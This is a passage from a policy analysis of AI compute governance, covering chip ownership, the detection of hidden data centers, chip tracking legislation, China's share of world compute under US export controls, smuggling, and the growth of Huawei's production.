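Ownership matters more for chips already sold. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the total. A government that wanted a register of existing chips could cover most of the world's AI compute by dealing with these five companies, all American.

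Epoch AI estimates each designer's sales and divides them among customers, since nobody has tracked individual chips to these owners. Nvidia, for example, said that its five largest customers provided slightly over half of its data center revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026. Epoch AI splits such totals using analysts' estimates and checks the result against what the customers spent on equipment and buildings. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 and Meta for about 13%. These estimates are good enough to show who holds most of the compute, but an inspector would need the companies' own records to find a particular chip.

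A chip's owner may also not be its user, and may be based in a different country from the chip. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that compute rented from a cloud company counts as the cloud company's, so most of what OpenAI and Anthropic use is listed under other companies. US companies often build data centers abroad, and the ownership data do not show where the chips are.

Epoch AI searches news reports, permits and satellite images to find large AI data centers. Analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling units, then estimate its compute from the chips its owner was probably installing at the time.

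The share of AI computing power that researchers have located has risen quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 2.5 million H100e in November 2025, about 15% of the total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a share of 44% by September 2026, across 86 sites. The latest estimate, from December 3, is 46% in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The share rose even though total computing power was growing fast, so researchers were locating computing power faster than companies were adding it.

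The 46% reflects one research group's progress more than what a government could find. Epoch AI works mostly from public sources, gives priority to the biggest sites and has its best coverage in the United States. A government could also demand electricity records and send inspectors. The gaps in Epoch AI's data are still informative, because the group warns that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

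### Why hidden chips are the weak point

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, gives the fullest treatment of new and existing chips as separate problems. They start from the principle that an international agreement on AI must cover every place with enough computing capacity to break it. Inspectors must therefore track new chips into monitored sites and find existing chips outside them. A third task is to stop anyone inside a monitored site from breaking the rules. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first.

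Koopmanschap and Barten start with Epoch AI's ownership data, in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips have a named owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to others. According to Epoch AI, the others include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and research labs. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

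These numbers are in H100e, although the paper calls them chips. If Google's 5 million H100e are about 25% of the total, the total must be about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* also compares 5.2 million operational H100e with the same 20.2 million. The two units are easy to confuse because makers had also shipped roughly 20 million physical chips by late 2025. Switching units therefore hardly changes the total, but it does change the breakdown. Nvidia's weakened H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, so the number of physical chips in China is probably well above 1.12 million.

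The paper also says that Epoch AI had located 15% of the 20.2 million chips. The 5.2 million it had located were 26% of the total, and the share has risen a lot since. This doesn't weaken the paper's main argument, which is about small sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a data center can be before each detection method stops working. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. At 100 H100e, everything fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

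Electricity records have the same limit. Earlier research estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. But a 100-kilowatt site would be hidden among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

Controls are harder to apply when owners try to hide their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit rests on a single analysis. Epoch AI has also found that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

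A hidden site of 10,000 H100e would have only 0.05% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but it could still break some proposed limits on AI training. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Running at 40% of its rated speed, the site would reach the strictest limit, 10²⁴, in about a day and a half, 10²⁵ in two weeks, and the loosest limit, 10²⁷, in four years.

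New chips are easier to control than existing ones because inspectors know where they come from. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each new chip from fabrication through packaging to a monitored data center, and halting production at any plant that inspectors cannot monitor. This works about equally well whether the agreement's limit is high or low. A lower limit would eventually make small secret chip plants worth building, but even those would be larger and easier to find than the data centers that could already break the agreement.

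Controlling production early limits the search for hidden chips. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to search only once, when the agreement begins, but if new chips keep leaking out, they have to keep searching. The paper considers only technical feasibility, not whether companies and governments would accept such close monitoring or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

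### Which controls reach old chips, and how soon

Some controls need no new chip design, so they can start sooner and also cover chips already in use.

| Control | Does it reach old chips? | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking from the factory | No | Needs access to plants, but no new chip technology |
| Security features built into chips | No | 5.5 to 8 years from development to wide coverage |
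| Location checks in software | Possibly, if owners install an update | About a year |
| Declarations by owners | Yes, if owners are honest | Could start at once |
| Inspections of data centers | Yes, at known sites | Could start once inspectors have access |
| Add-on security processors | Yes, at known sites | Up to two years to design and test, then time to fit them |

Software location checks, which time a chip's reply to a signal, are the most promising way to get quick results on new chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that a software-only version seemed feasible and relatively cheap. A later IAPS report by Avellar, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes several export verification methods that could be in place in about a year.

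In principle, a software update could add the same check to older chips. But smugglers have no reason to install it, and owners may be able to get past the security of existing chips and fake a reply. The update would therefore work best with a register of who bought which chips, so that officials could follow up on chips that never replied.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains how his team compared five broad ways of verifying a chip's location. Only physical inspections and signal timing met the team's requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Video inspections, inspections by mail and inventory software were not secure enough. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. Feldgoise still sees inspections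 as a useful supplement, especially when a signal suggests that a chip has moved.

Every method that reaches old chips depends on the owner cooperating or on someone finding the site. These methods would work well for the 71% of compute that five large US companies own, but much less well for smuggled chips, whose owners have the most reason to hide them.

### Where the US bills stand

The main US proposal on location checks is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, shared by Senator Banks's office in July 2026, reported that senators would add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress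 nearly always passes.

It was not yet law in mid-November 2026. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill by October (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November, lawmakers were still considering whether to include the chip bills in the Senate's version, and Rehman (2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*) expected the final text in December.

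The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to one year after enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip, but it need not be a signal from the chip. Rehman points out that periodic on-site audits would also qualify, and objects that owners could move chips before an inspection they expected. In June, Huizenga proposed an amendment to the House defense bill (House Rules Committee, 2026) that begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms, so the final law may start more slowly.

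The semiconductor industry's trade group opposed the bill in March and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, one of its members, seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him during technical discussions that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

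Even if it passes, the act would cover only part of the flow and very little of the stock. It applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would not cover chips that stay in US data centers, or chips already installed abroad unless they change hands or move to another country. An August 2025 version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) explicitly required the mechanism to be in place before a chip is exported or transferred. These limits fit the act's purpose of catching smuggling to China, but they also mean that the act would not give the US government control over most of the world's compute.

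Another bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, could help with chips already sold. It would reward and protect people who report export violations, and they can expose smuggled chips of any age, including older ones that lack features built into new chips. The bill passed the Senate in May 2026 and still needed the House's approval, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

### What a year of delay costs

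If Congress passes the Chip Security Act around the end of 2026, its one-year deadline will fall around the end of 2027. Suppose a much broader control, covering every new AI chip in the world, began then. If the stock of AI computing power grew 2.5x a year, it would be 15.6 times as large by the end of 2030, and chips that predate the control would make up 6% of it. If the control started a year later, they would make up 16%.

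| Control starts at the end of | Share of end-2030 stock outside it | Amount outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 130 million H100e |
| 2028 | 16% | 330 million H100e |
| 2029 | 40% | 830 million H100e |

Each year of delay multiplies the uncovered share by 2.5, because a control misses all the chips that already exist when it starts. The amounts assume that the stock reaches 53 million H100e at the end of 2026 and keeps growing 2.5 times a year, to about 2.1 billion at the end of 2030. On that path, delaying the start from 2027 to 2028 would leave another 200 million H100e uncovered, ten times the total stock at the end of 2025.

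A real control would miss some new chips as well. If it covered 85.5% of new compute, as in the earlier example, a control that started at the end of 2027 would reach 80% of the stock by the end of 2030. Starting a year later would lower that share to 72%. Halving leakage from 10% to 5% would raise it to 84%, a change about half as large.

That ranking reverses over time. By the end of 2033, the late start would lower the covered share by only half a percentage point, because the extra uncovered chips would by then add little to the total. Halving leakage would raise the share by nearly five points. A government that cares mainly about the next few years should act quickly, even with an imperfect control, while one planning for a decade has more reason to get the control right.

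Registering old chips would also reduce the effect of delay. If the five largest owners declared all their chips on the first day, and still held 71% of the stock, the control would cover 71% of the stock at the start instead of none. Coverage would reach 85% by the end of 2030, and a year's delay would lower that figure by less than two percentage points. A declaration is a weaker control than a security feature, since it shows where a chip is but can't stop anyone from using it. But it would come years sooner, and it would provide most of what is needed for a rule that mainly depends on knowing where chips are.

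### A small share can still be a lot of compute

In the best case above, old chips are only 6% of the stock at the end of 2030, but that is 130 million H100e, more than six times the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the five largest owners still held 71% of those chips and declared them, about 38 million H100e would remain. For comparison, Epoch AI expected the largest AI data center to reach about 1.1 million H100e in July 2026.

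Smuggling shows how a small share of computing power can matter. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips provide at most a few percent of the world's compute, but that is as much as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

A fall in the share of computing power outside controls helps a government that wants to stay ahead, but not one that wants to prevent anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability. Better algorithms make this second goal harder because they reduce the computing power needed to reach that level, so a hidden cluster can become more dangerous without adding chips.

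Aarne and Petrie's reply is that the leaders can use their stronger systems for defense. A cluster of 100,000 H100e was the largest in the world in September 2024, but it would be only about a tenth the size of the largest in mid-2026, so anyone hiding one would be well behind. The old chips are also spread among many owners, and gathering them at one large site would make them easier to detect. The reply is a good one for cyberattacks, because a stronger model can find and patch flaws before a weaker one exploits them. It is much less convincing for a weapon against which no defense exists, because someone with a tenth of the leader's computing power may still be able to build it.

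## How have export controls changed China's share since 2022?

China's share of the world's AI compute has fallen since the United States restricted chip sales in October 2022, but how far depends on which chips are counted as China's. Chips that Chinese companies bought legally or made at home fell from about 12% of the compute sold in 2022 and 2023 to just over 5% of the stock at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips raise the later figure to about 9%, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad raise it to about 14%. The controls account for most of the recorded fall, but smuggling and renting offset much of it.

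### Four years of changing rules

Washington has tightened and loosened its rules several times, and since mid-2025 Beijing has restricted imports too.

| Date | What changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US bars sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | The US bars the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the H20, with about 15% of the H100's rated speed |
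| April 2025 | The US requires a license for the H20 | H20 sales stop |
| July 2025 | The US lifts its H20 restrictions | Beijing restricts H20 imports |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that he will allow H200 sales | A January 2026 rule sets up case-by-case licenses |
| August 2026 | Beijing clears the first H200 deliveries | ByteDance and Tencent receive chips |
| November 2026 | The US requires licenses for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Nvidia has already stopped shipping H200s to China |

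The first rule did little to reduce China's purchases. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which attempts to count every chip that Chinese companies can use, estimates that China bought Nvidia and AMD chips totaling about 63,000 H100e between 2020 and October 2022, and A800s and H800s totaling about 155,000 H100e in the following year. The A800 and H800 were roughly as fast at arithmetic as the A100 and H100, because Nvidia had only needed to slow the links between chips to get under the limit.

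The 2023 rule closed that gap by limiting arithmetic speed much more strictly. China then bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, but together they equaled only 224,000 H100e. That measure understates their value for inference, because the H20 is unusually well suited to it.

The H200, which the US now allows Nvidia to sell to China under license, has over six times the processing power of the H20. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each Chinese buyer's US-licensed allowance was probably up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At a reported price of $27,000 each, that is about 90,000 H200s. On November 17, Nvidia's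 interim chief executive said the company was no longer shipping them but gave no reason.

Around 600,000 more H200s remained in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. They would be worth about $16 billion at the same price, nearly seven times the quarter's reported sales, so it is unclear who has paid for them.

### How much compute China has

The lowest estimate of China's share, from Epoch AI's ownership data, is just over 5%, or about 1.1 million H100e. That share has been falling. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

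Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, gives a second estimate based on customs records and Chinese production. It reports that about 10% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Trade records can show where advanced AI chips go because nearly all of them pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, adds that China has about 18% of the chips by number. The average chip in China is therefore only about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

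Customs records can include smuggled chips that sales records assign to other countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*) interprets this gap as a sign of smuggling. Such discrepancies could explain much of the difference between the 5% and 10% estimates of China's share.

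ChinaTalk's count is higher still, at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It has four parts:

- 460,000 H100e of legal imports (395,000 to 570,000)
- 452,000 of smuggled chips (194,000 to 1.3 million)
- 904,000 of Chinese-made chips (560,000 to 1.1 million)
- 1,026,000 of chips rented abroad (600,000 to 1.8 million)

These figures agree more closely than the headline shares do. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei chips add up to 1.16 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's 1.1 million. Most of the remaining difference comes from the other categories.

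| What counts as China's | H100e | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips (Epoch AI, end of 2025) | 1.1 million | Just over 5% |
| The same, plus Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips | 1.8 million (1.4 to 2.7 million) | 9% (7% to 13%) |
| All chips inside China (ChinaTalk) | 1.8 million | 9% |
| Chips traced through customs and production data (Epoch AI, since 2022) | – | About 10% |
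| All chips inside China or rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | 14% (9% to 24%) |

Three ways of counting the chips inside China put its share at 9% or 10%. Their agreement is weaker evidence because ChinaTalk took its figures for legal imports and Huawei from Epoch AI. Both sources arrive at 1.8 million H100e, but ChinaTalk counts fewer smuggled chips and adds about 200,000 H100e from smaller Chinese designers. The customs estimate is the most independent check on the other two.

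ChinaTalk also commissioned a demand-side estimate, based on how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. It came out at nearly the same 2.8 million H100e, although the two analysts compared their work only after finishing. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident in the number only to within a factor of ten.

### How many chips smugglers brought in

The earlier range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e for smuggled chips comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the median at 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world's compute but roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of the compute in China.

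Epoch AI's estimate combines two methods. The first starts from indictments and press reports of chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. It gives a median of 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells, and gives 700,000. Epoch AI puts more weight on the first method because the indictments contain specific quantities.

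Publicly alleged smuggling cases alone total nearly 300,000 H100e, and two of them account for about nine tenths of that. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The amount of undetected smuggling is even more uncertain. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter of all smuggling is detected, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

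Other estimates are lower but well within this range. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates 140,000 chips for 2024, and Epoch AI estimates 169,000. Judging by the value of the chips in the two largest alleged cases, the trade gap with Malaysia would account for roughly 170,000 to 200,000 H100e over two years.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives the newest figure, reporting that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is about 1.5 million H100e if the power figure includes cooling and other equipment, or up to 2.2 million if it covers only the chips. Either number is close to or above the top of Epoch AI's range, but the total may include chips smuggled in 2026.

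Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from about 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because smugglers moved to more powerful chips and the H20 ban increased demand. As a share of the compute made outside China, though, it only rose from about 3% to 4%. The uncertainty interval for 2025 runs from 1.5% to 10%, so the 10% leakage in the earlier worked example is near the pessimistic end for smuggling so far.

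Chinese companies added about 580,000 H100e in 2025 through legal purchases and Huawei. A leakage rate of 4% nearly doubled that gain, though it hardly affects the US share of the world's compute. The leak is large relative to China's other supply because the rest of the world produces more than twenty times as much compute as Huawei does.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Renting is the largest of ChinaTalk's four categories and the least certain. US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to use advanced chips in foreign data centers until November 2026, as long as nobody shipped the chips to China. ChinaTalk assigned ranges to known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and added a multiplier for unreported ones. The biggest uncertainty is the size of a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving Oracle and the Chinese company ByteDance. All four big American cloud companies declined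 to tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese customers.

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably can't use these chips for large training runs because of long-distance signal delays. A reader objected that the delays should not prevent training. That seems right, because training needs very fast links among the chips in a data center, but the engineers can be on another continent. The reader suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

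The new US rule could reduce this rented compute quickly. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. One H100 counts as nearly 16,000 units, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold, and linked data centers count as one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, said the rule aims to close a way around its limits on physical shipments (BIS (2026)).

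The rule also uses control over the flow of new chips to influence how the existing stock is used. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one may face restrictions on future chip exports. A cloud company that needs new chips every year therefore has a strong reason to stop renting its old ones to those customers without a license, even without inspections. The threat is much weaker for an owner that doesn't plan to expand.

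Morrison Foerster expects disputes over how to add up linked data centers and says some of the rule's claims about earlier arrangements can be contested. The rule also requires licenses for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-owned buyers. If the rule ended all large-scale renting, the share of world compute available to Chinese companies would, by ChinaTalk's figures, fall from about 14% to 9%.

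### Did the stock follow the flow?

The controls left China the chips it already had, so they are a test of how quickly a change in the flow of new chips changes the stock. Combining ChinaTalk's counts of legal imports with Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output and world sales gives China's recorded share of each year's new compute.

| Period | World sales (H100e) | China's legal imports and Huawei chips | Share of new compute | Share of all compute sold since 2022 |
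|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 1.6 million | About 190,000 | 12% | 12% |
| 2024 | 5.3 million | About 370,000 | 7% | 8% |
| 2025 | 13 million | About 580,000 | 4.5% | 5.7% |

The yearly figures are approximate. They assume that China bought its H20s at an even pace from January 2024 to March 2025. The 12% could be between 10% and 14%, depending on how many A100s China bought in 2022. The last column ends at 5.7%, close to the 5.5% in Epoch AI's ownership data.

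China's share of new compute fell by about five percentage points in 2024, and its share of the total stock fell by four points in the same year. There was very little delay because the total had more than quadrupled, which meant new chips already made up over three quarters of it.

The mixing formula gives the same result. The stock grew about twelvefold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, so the old chips made up 8% of it by the end. China had 12% of the old chips and about 5.2% of the new ones, which gives a predicted share of 5.7%. This agreement only confirms the arithmetic, because the prediction and the observation use much of the same data.

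At the end of 2024, a forecast that assumed China would keep taking 7% of new compute would have put its share of total compute at 7.3% a year later. The formula predicted well how fast new chips would replace old ones, but the actual share was nearly two points lower because China's share of new compute fell again.

China's starting share, by contrast, has little effect on its share now. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who wrote *China's AI Chip Deficit*, notes that Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls. That revenue included products other than AI chips, so it doesn't measure how much AI compute China had. But even if China bought 25% of the compute sold in 2022 instead of 10%, its share at the end of 2025 would be only 0.2 percentage points higher, because chips from 2022 make up 1.4% of the total.

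### What caused the fall

China's recorded purchases more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, while world sales rose about tenfold. China's share could have fallen simply because American companies were spending so much, so the decline does not prove that the controls worked.

Prices help separate the two explanations. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s, or about $14 billion in 2024 if sales were spread evenly over time. That $14 billion was around 14% of Nvidia's AI compute revenue for roughly the same year, so China was still a major customer. It got little compute for the money because the H20 cost over 40% as much as an H100 but had only 15% of its rated speed. The table below shows what would have happened if Chinese buyers had spent $14 billion a year on the best chips available, which were H100s in 2024 and B300s in 2025.

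| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China's actual share of new compute | 7% | 4.5% |
| Its share if $14 billion a year had bought unrestricted chips | 13% | 10.5% |

In 2024, the restrictions account for the whole fall in China's share. Without them, the same spending would have kept the share at or slightly above its earlier 12%. In 2025, the restrictions and Beijing's own limits together account for about six points of the difference between 12% and 4.5%. The remaining one or two points come from the assumption that Chinese spending stayed flat while spending elsewhere surged.

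This rough calculation assumes that world production is fixed, so any extra chips for China would have come from other buyers. It also counts all of Huawei's sales, although some of its customers would have preferred Nvidia. Their purchases from Nvidia would still have added to China's compute. Smuggled chips don't change the gap much, because their buyers would presumably have bought them legally if they could.

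The assumption about flat spending is the most debatable. US cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. McGuire argues that Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't get the chips to fill large data centers. If so, even the part of the fall in China's share that seems to come from the American spending boom is partly an effect of the controls. China's purchases in 2024 support this view, since buyers who paid $14 billion for weakened chips would probably have spent more on better ones. But nobody can observe what they would have spent, and the American boom would have been enormous anyway.

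Beijing's restrictions had a small effect in 2025. If H20 sales had resumed in July at their earlier pace, China would have gained about 90,000 H100e by the end of the year, or 0.7% of that year's world supply. The limits on the H20's speed had a far larger effect than Beijing's refusal to import it.

The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal more than half of all the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. US rules allowed the sales in 2026, so the immediate barrier was the Chinese government. The chips also become less important the longer they are delayed. They would have been 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but will be only about 1.1% at the end of 2026 if the stock keeps growing at its recent pace.

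AsiaOne says Beijing is limiting imports of American chips because it wants to reduce its dependence on American technology. The events of 2026 fit that explanation better than McGuire's. Writing soon after the decision to allow H200 sales, McGuire thought the refusal to import H20s was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. Washington did then offer better chips, which fits his explanation, but Beijing held back most of those too, even as Chinese companies faced growing demand for compute. Beijing may also be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

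### What H200 exports cost the United States

Exports to China can also reduce the supply of chips for everyone else. The January 2026 rule therefore requires exporters to certify that their sales will not delay orders from US customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. It also limits exports of each chip model to half the volume shipped for use in the United States. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, estimates that this would permit between 817,000 and one million chips, nearly all of them H200s.

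IFP treats chips already in stock separately from newly made ones. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and demand for them seemed weak. Its sales of H100s and H200s outside China had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025. IFP found little public evidence that exporting this stock at current prices would deprive American buyers. The evidence is mixed, though, because the price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, and US customers might have bought more at the $27,000 price offered to China.

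Producing new H200s uses memory that could provide more computing power in other chips. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM and Nvidia's B200 uses eight of the same kind, so the memory for 100,000 H200s could instead go into 75,000 B200s, with 1.7 times the total processing performance. The same memory would provide nearly twice the H200s' performance in Amazon's Trainium3 or AMD's MI355X, and about 2.6 times in Microsoft's Maia 200.

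These ratios are upper limits that apply only if memory makers cannot increase output at all. But memory makers had already sold out their HBM for 2026, and Nvidia moved production capacity from H200s to its next generation of chips in March, after making about 250,000 H200s for China. By IFP's ratio, making those H200s could have displaced up to 425,000 H100e of B200s for other buyers, or about 1.3% of the 33 million H100e that the industry would sell in 2026 at its recent growth rate.

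IFP concludes that the United States loses more compute than China gains from each newly made H200. This is true in absolute terms, but China's gain is proportionally larger. A million H200s would nearly double the compute that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. If all of them were newly made, the loss elsewhere would be at most 1.7 million H100e, about 5% of a year's world sales. China's gain therefore affects the gap between the two countries more than the American loss does. The chips stuck in Hong Kong are the worst case for total supply, because they used scarce components and nobody is running them.

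China has so far received far fewer H200s than either side of the debate expected. McGuire estimated that exporting three million in 2026 would give China more compute that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million. U.S. officials seem to have wanted the sales to go ahead. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that the head of BIS pressed staff to speed up approvals. But by November, several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 chips each.

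### Does less compute mean weaker AI?

Even if controls reduce China's share of compute, they may not slow its AI by the same amount. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that the policy relies too much on hardware, because smuggling is widespread and better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. It also argues that countries compete on how widely they use AI, and that smaller models on ordinary chips may be enough for much of that use. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model at a far lower price than its American rivals.

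The smuggling argument is the weakest of these on the evidence so far. Smugglers brought in a great deal of compute by Chinese standards, but Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that they could bring in the millions of chips needed to substantially close the gap with the large US cloud companies. Smuggled chips may also be less useful than legal ones because Nvidia does not service them.

DeepSeek is a better objection, but its older stock of chips partly explains its success. The company reported training V3, the base model for its well-known R1, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. Controls on new chips could not have taken those away, but they affect what DeepSeek can do next. The company has repeatedly described access to compute as its biggest constraint, including in a technical paper from December 2025. McGuire adds that the compute used for the largest training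 runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a fixed supply of chips falls behind quickly.

Better algorithms also help companies with more chips. If everyone can do twice as much with each chip, a company with ten times the compute still has a tenfold advantage. Controls on the flow of chips can therefore keep China behind the leading American companies, even though they can't keep it below a fixed level of capability for long.

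Chatham House wants to keep export controls. It accepts evidence that they limit the compute available to Chinese companies, and recommends adding limits on compute for training, checks on who uses powerful systems through the cloud, and restrictions on what users can do with them. It also warns that Washington's policy changes make it hard for allies to plan. The November 2026 rule on remote access is a step toward the recommended cloud checks, but exporters have had to adjust to another change.

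## Could Chinese chip production overturn the argument?

Chinese chip production could overturn the argument only if it grows faster than everyone else's for many years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and a memory shortage will probably keep it far behind until at least 2030. The outlook after that is much less certain.

### The condition for reversal

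Controls on US designers don't cover chips that Chinese companies design and make in China. Those chips lower the ceiling *a* on the controllable share, and faster growth of the world's stock cannot raise that ceiling.

If Chinese makers supplied a constant 3% of new compute, the ceiling would stay at 97%, which would do little harm. The argument fails if the Chinese share keeps rising. Let u be the factor by which uncontrolled output grows each year, c the same factor for controlled output, and R today's ratio of uncontrolled to controlled output. Then:

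Ratio after t years = R × (u/c)^t

If u is smaller than c, the ratio shrinks toward zero. If u is larger, uncontrolled output eventually catches up:

Years to parity in annual output = ln(1/R) / ln(u/c)

Epoch AI's central estimates for 2026 are 0.88 million H100e for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Nvidia makes 26 times as much. If Huawei's output doubled relative to Nvidia's every year, parity would take 4.7 years.

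Huawei would match Nvidia's annual output before it matched Nvidia's stock, because the chips Nvidia sold while it was ahead are still running. If Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold a year and Huawei's grows fivefold, the earlier formula for steady growth gives Nvidia a stock of 1.67 times its latest year's sales and Huawei a stock of 1.25 times its own. Huawei's annual output then has to reach 1.33 times Nvidia's before the stocks are equal, which happens five months after their annual outputs are equal. The delay would be longer if world growth slowed.

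| Huawei's growth relative to Nvidia's (u/c) | Huawei's yearly growth if Nvidia grows 2.5-fold | Parity in annual output | Parity in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 2.5-fold or less | Never | Never |
| 1.25 | 3.1-fold | 14.6 years | 15.2 years |
| 1.5 | 3.75-fold | 8.0 years | 8.5 years |
| 2 | 5-fold | 4.7 years | 5.1 years |
| 3 | 7.5-fold | 3.0 years | 3.3 years |

Huawei's growth is well below these rates. Its output is estimated to rise about 1.7-fold, from 530,000 H100e in 2025 to 880,000 in 2026. If world sales grow 2.5-fold in the same year, Huawei's share of new compute will fall from about 4% to under 3%.

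Leakage would bring the reversal forward a little. If a tenth of Nvidia's output leaked, the controlled share of new compute would drop below half once Huawei made 80% as much as Nvidia, about four months before it matched Nvidia's output.

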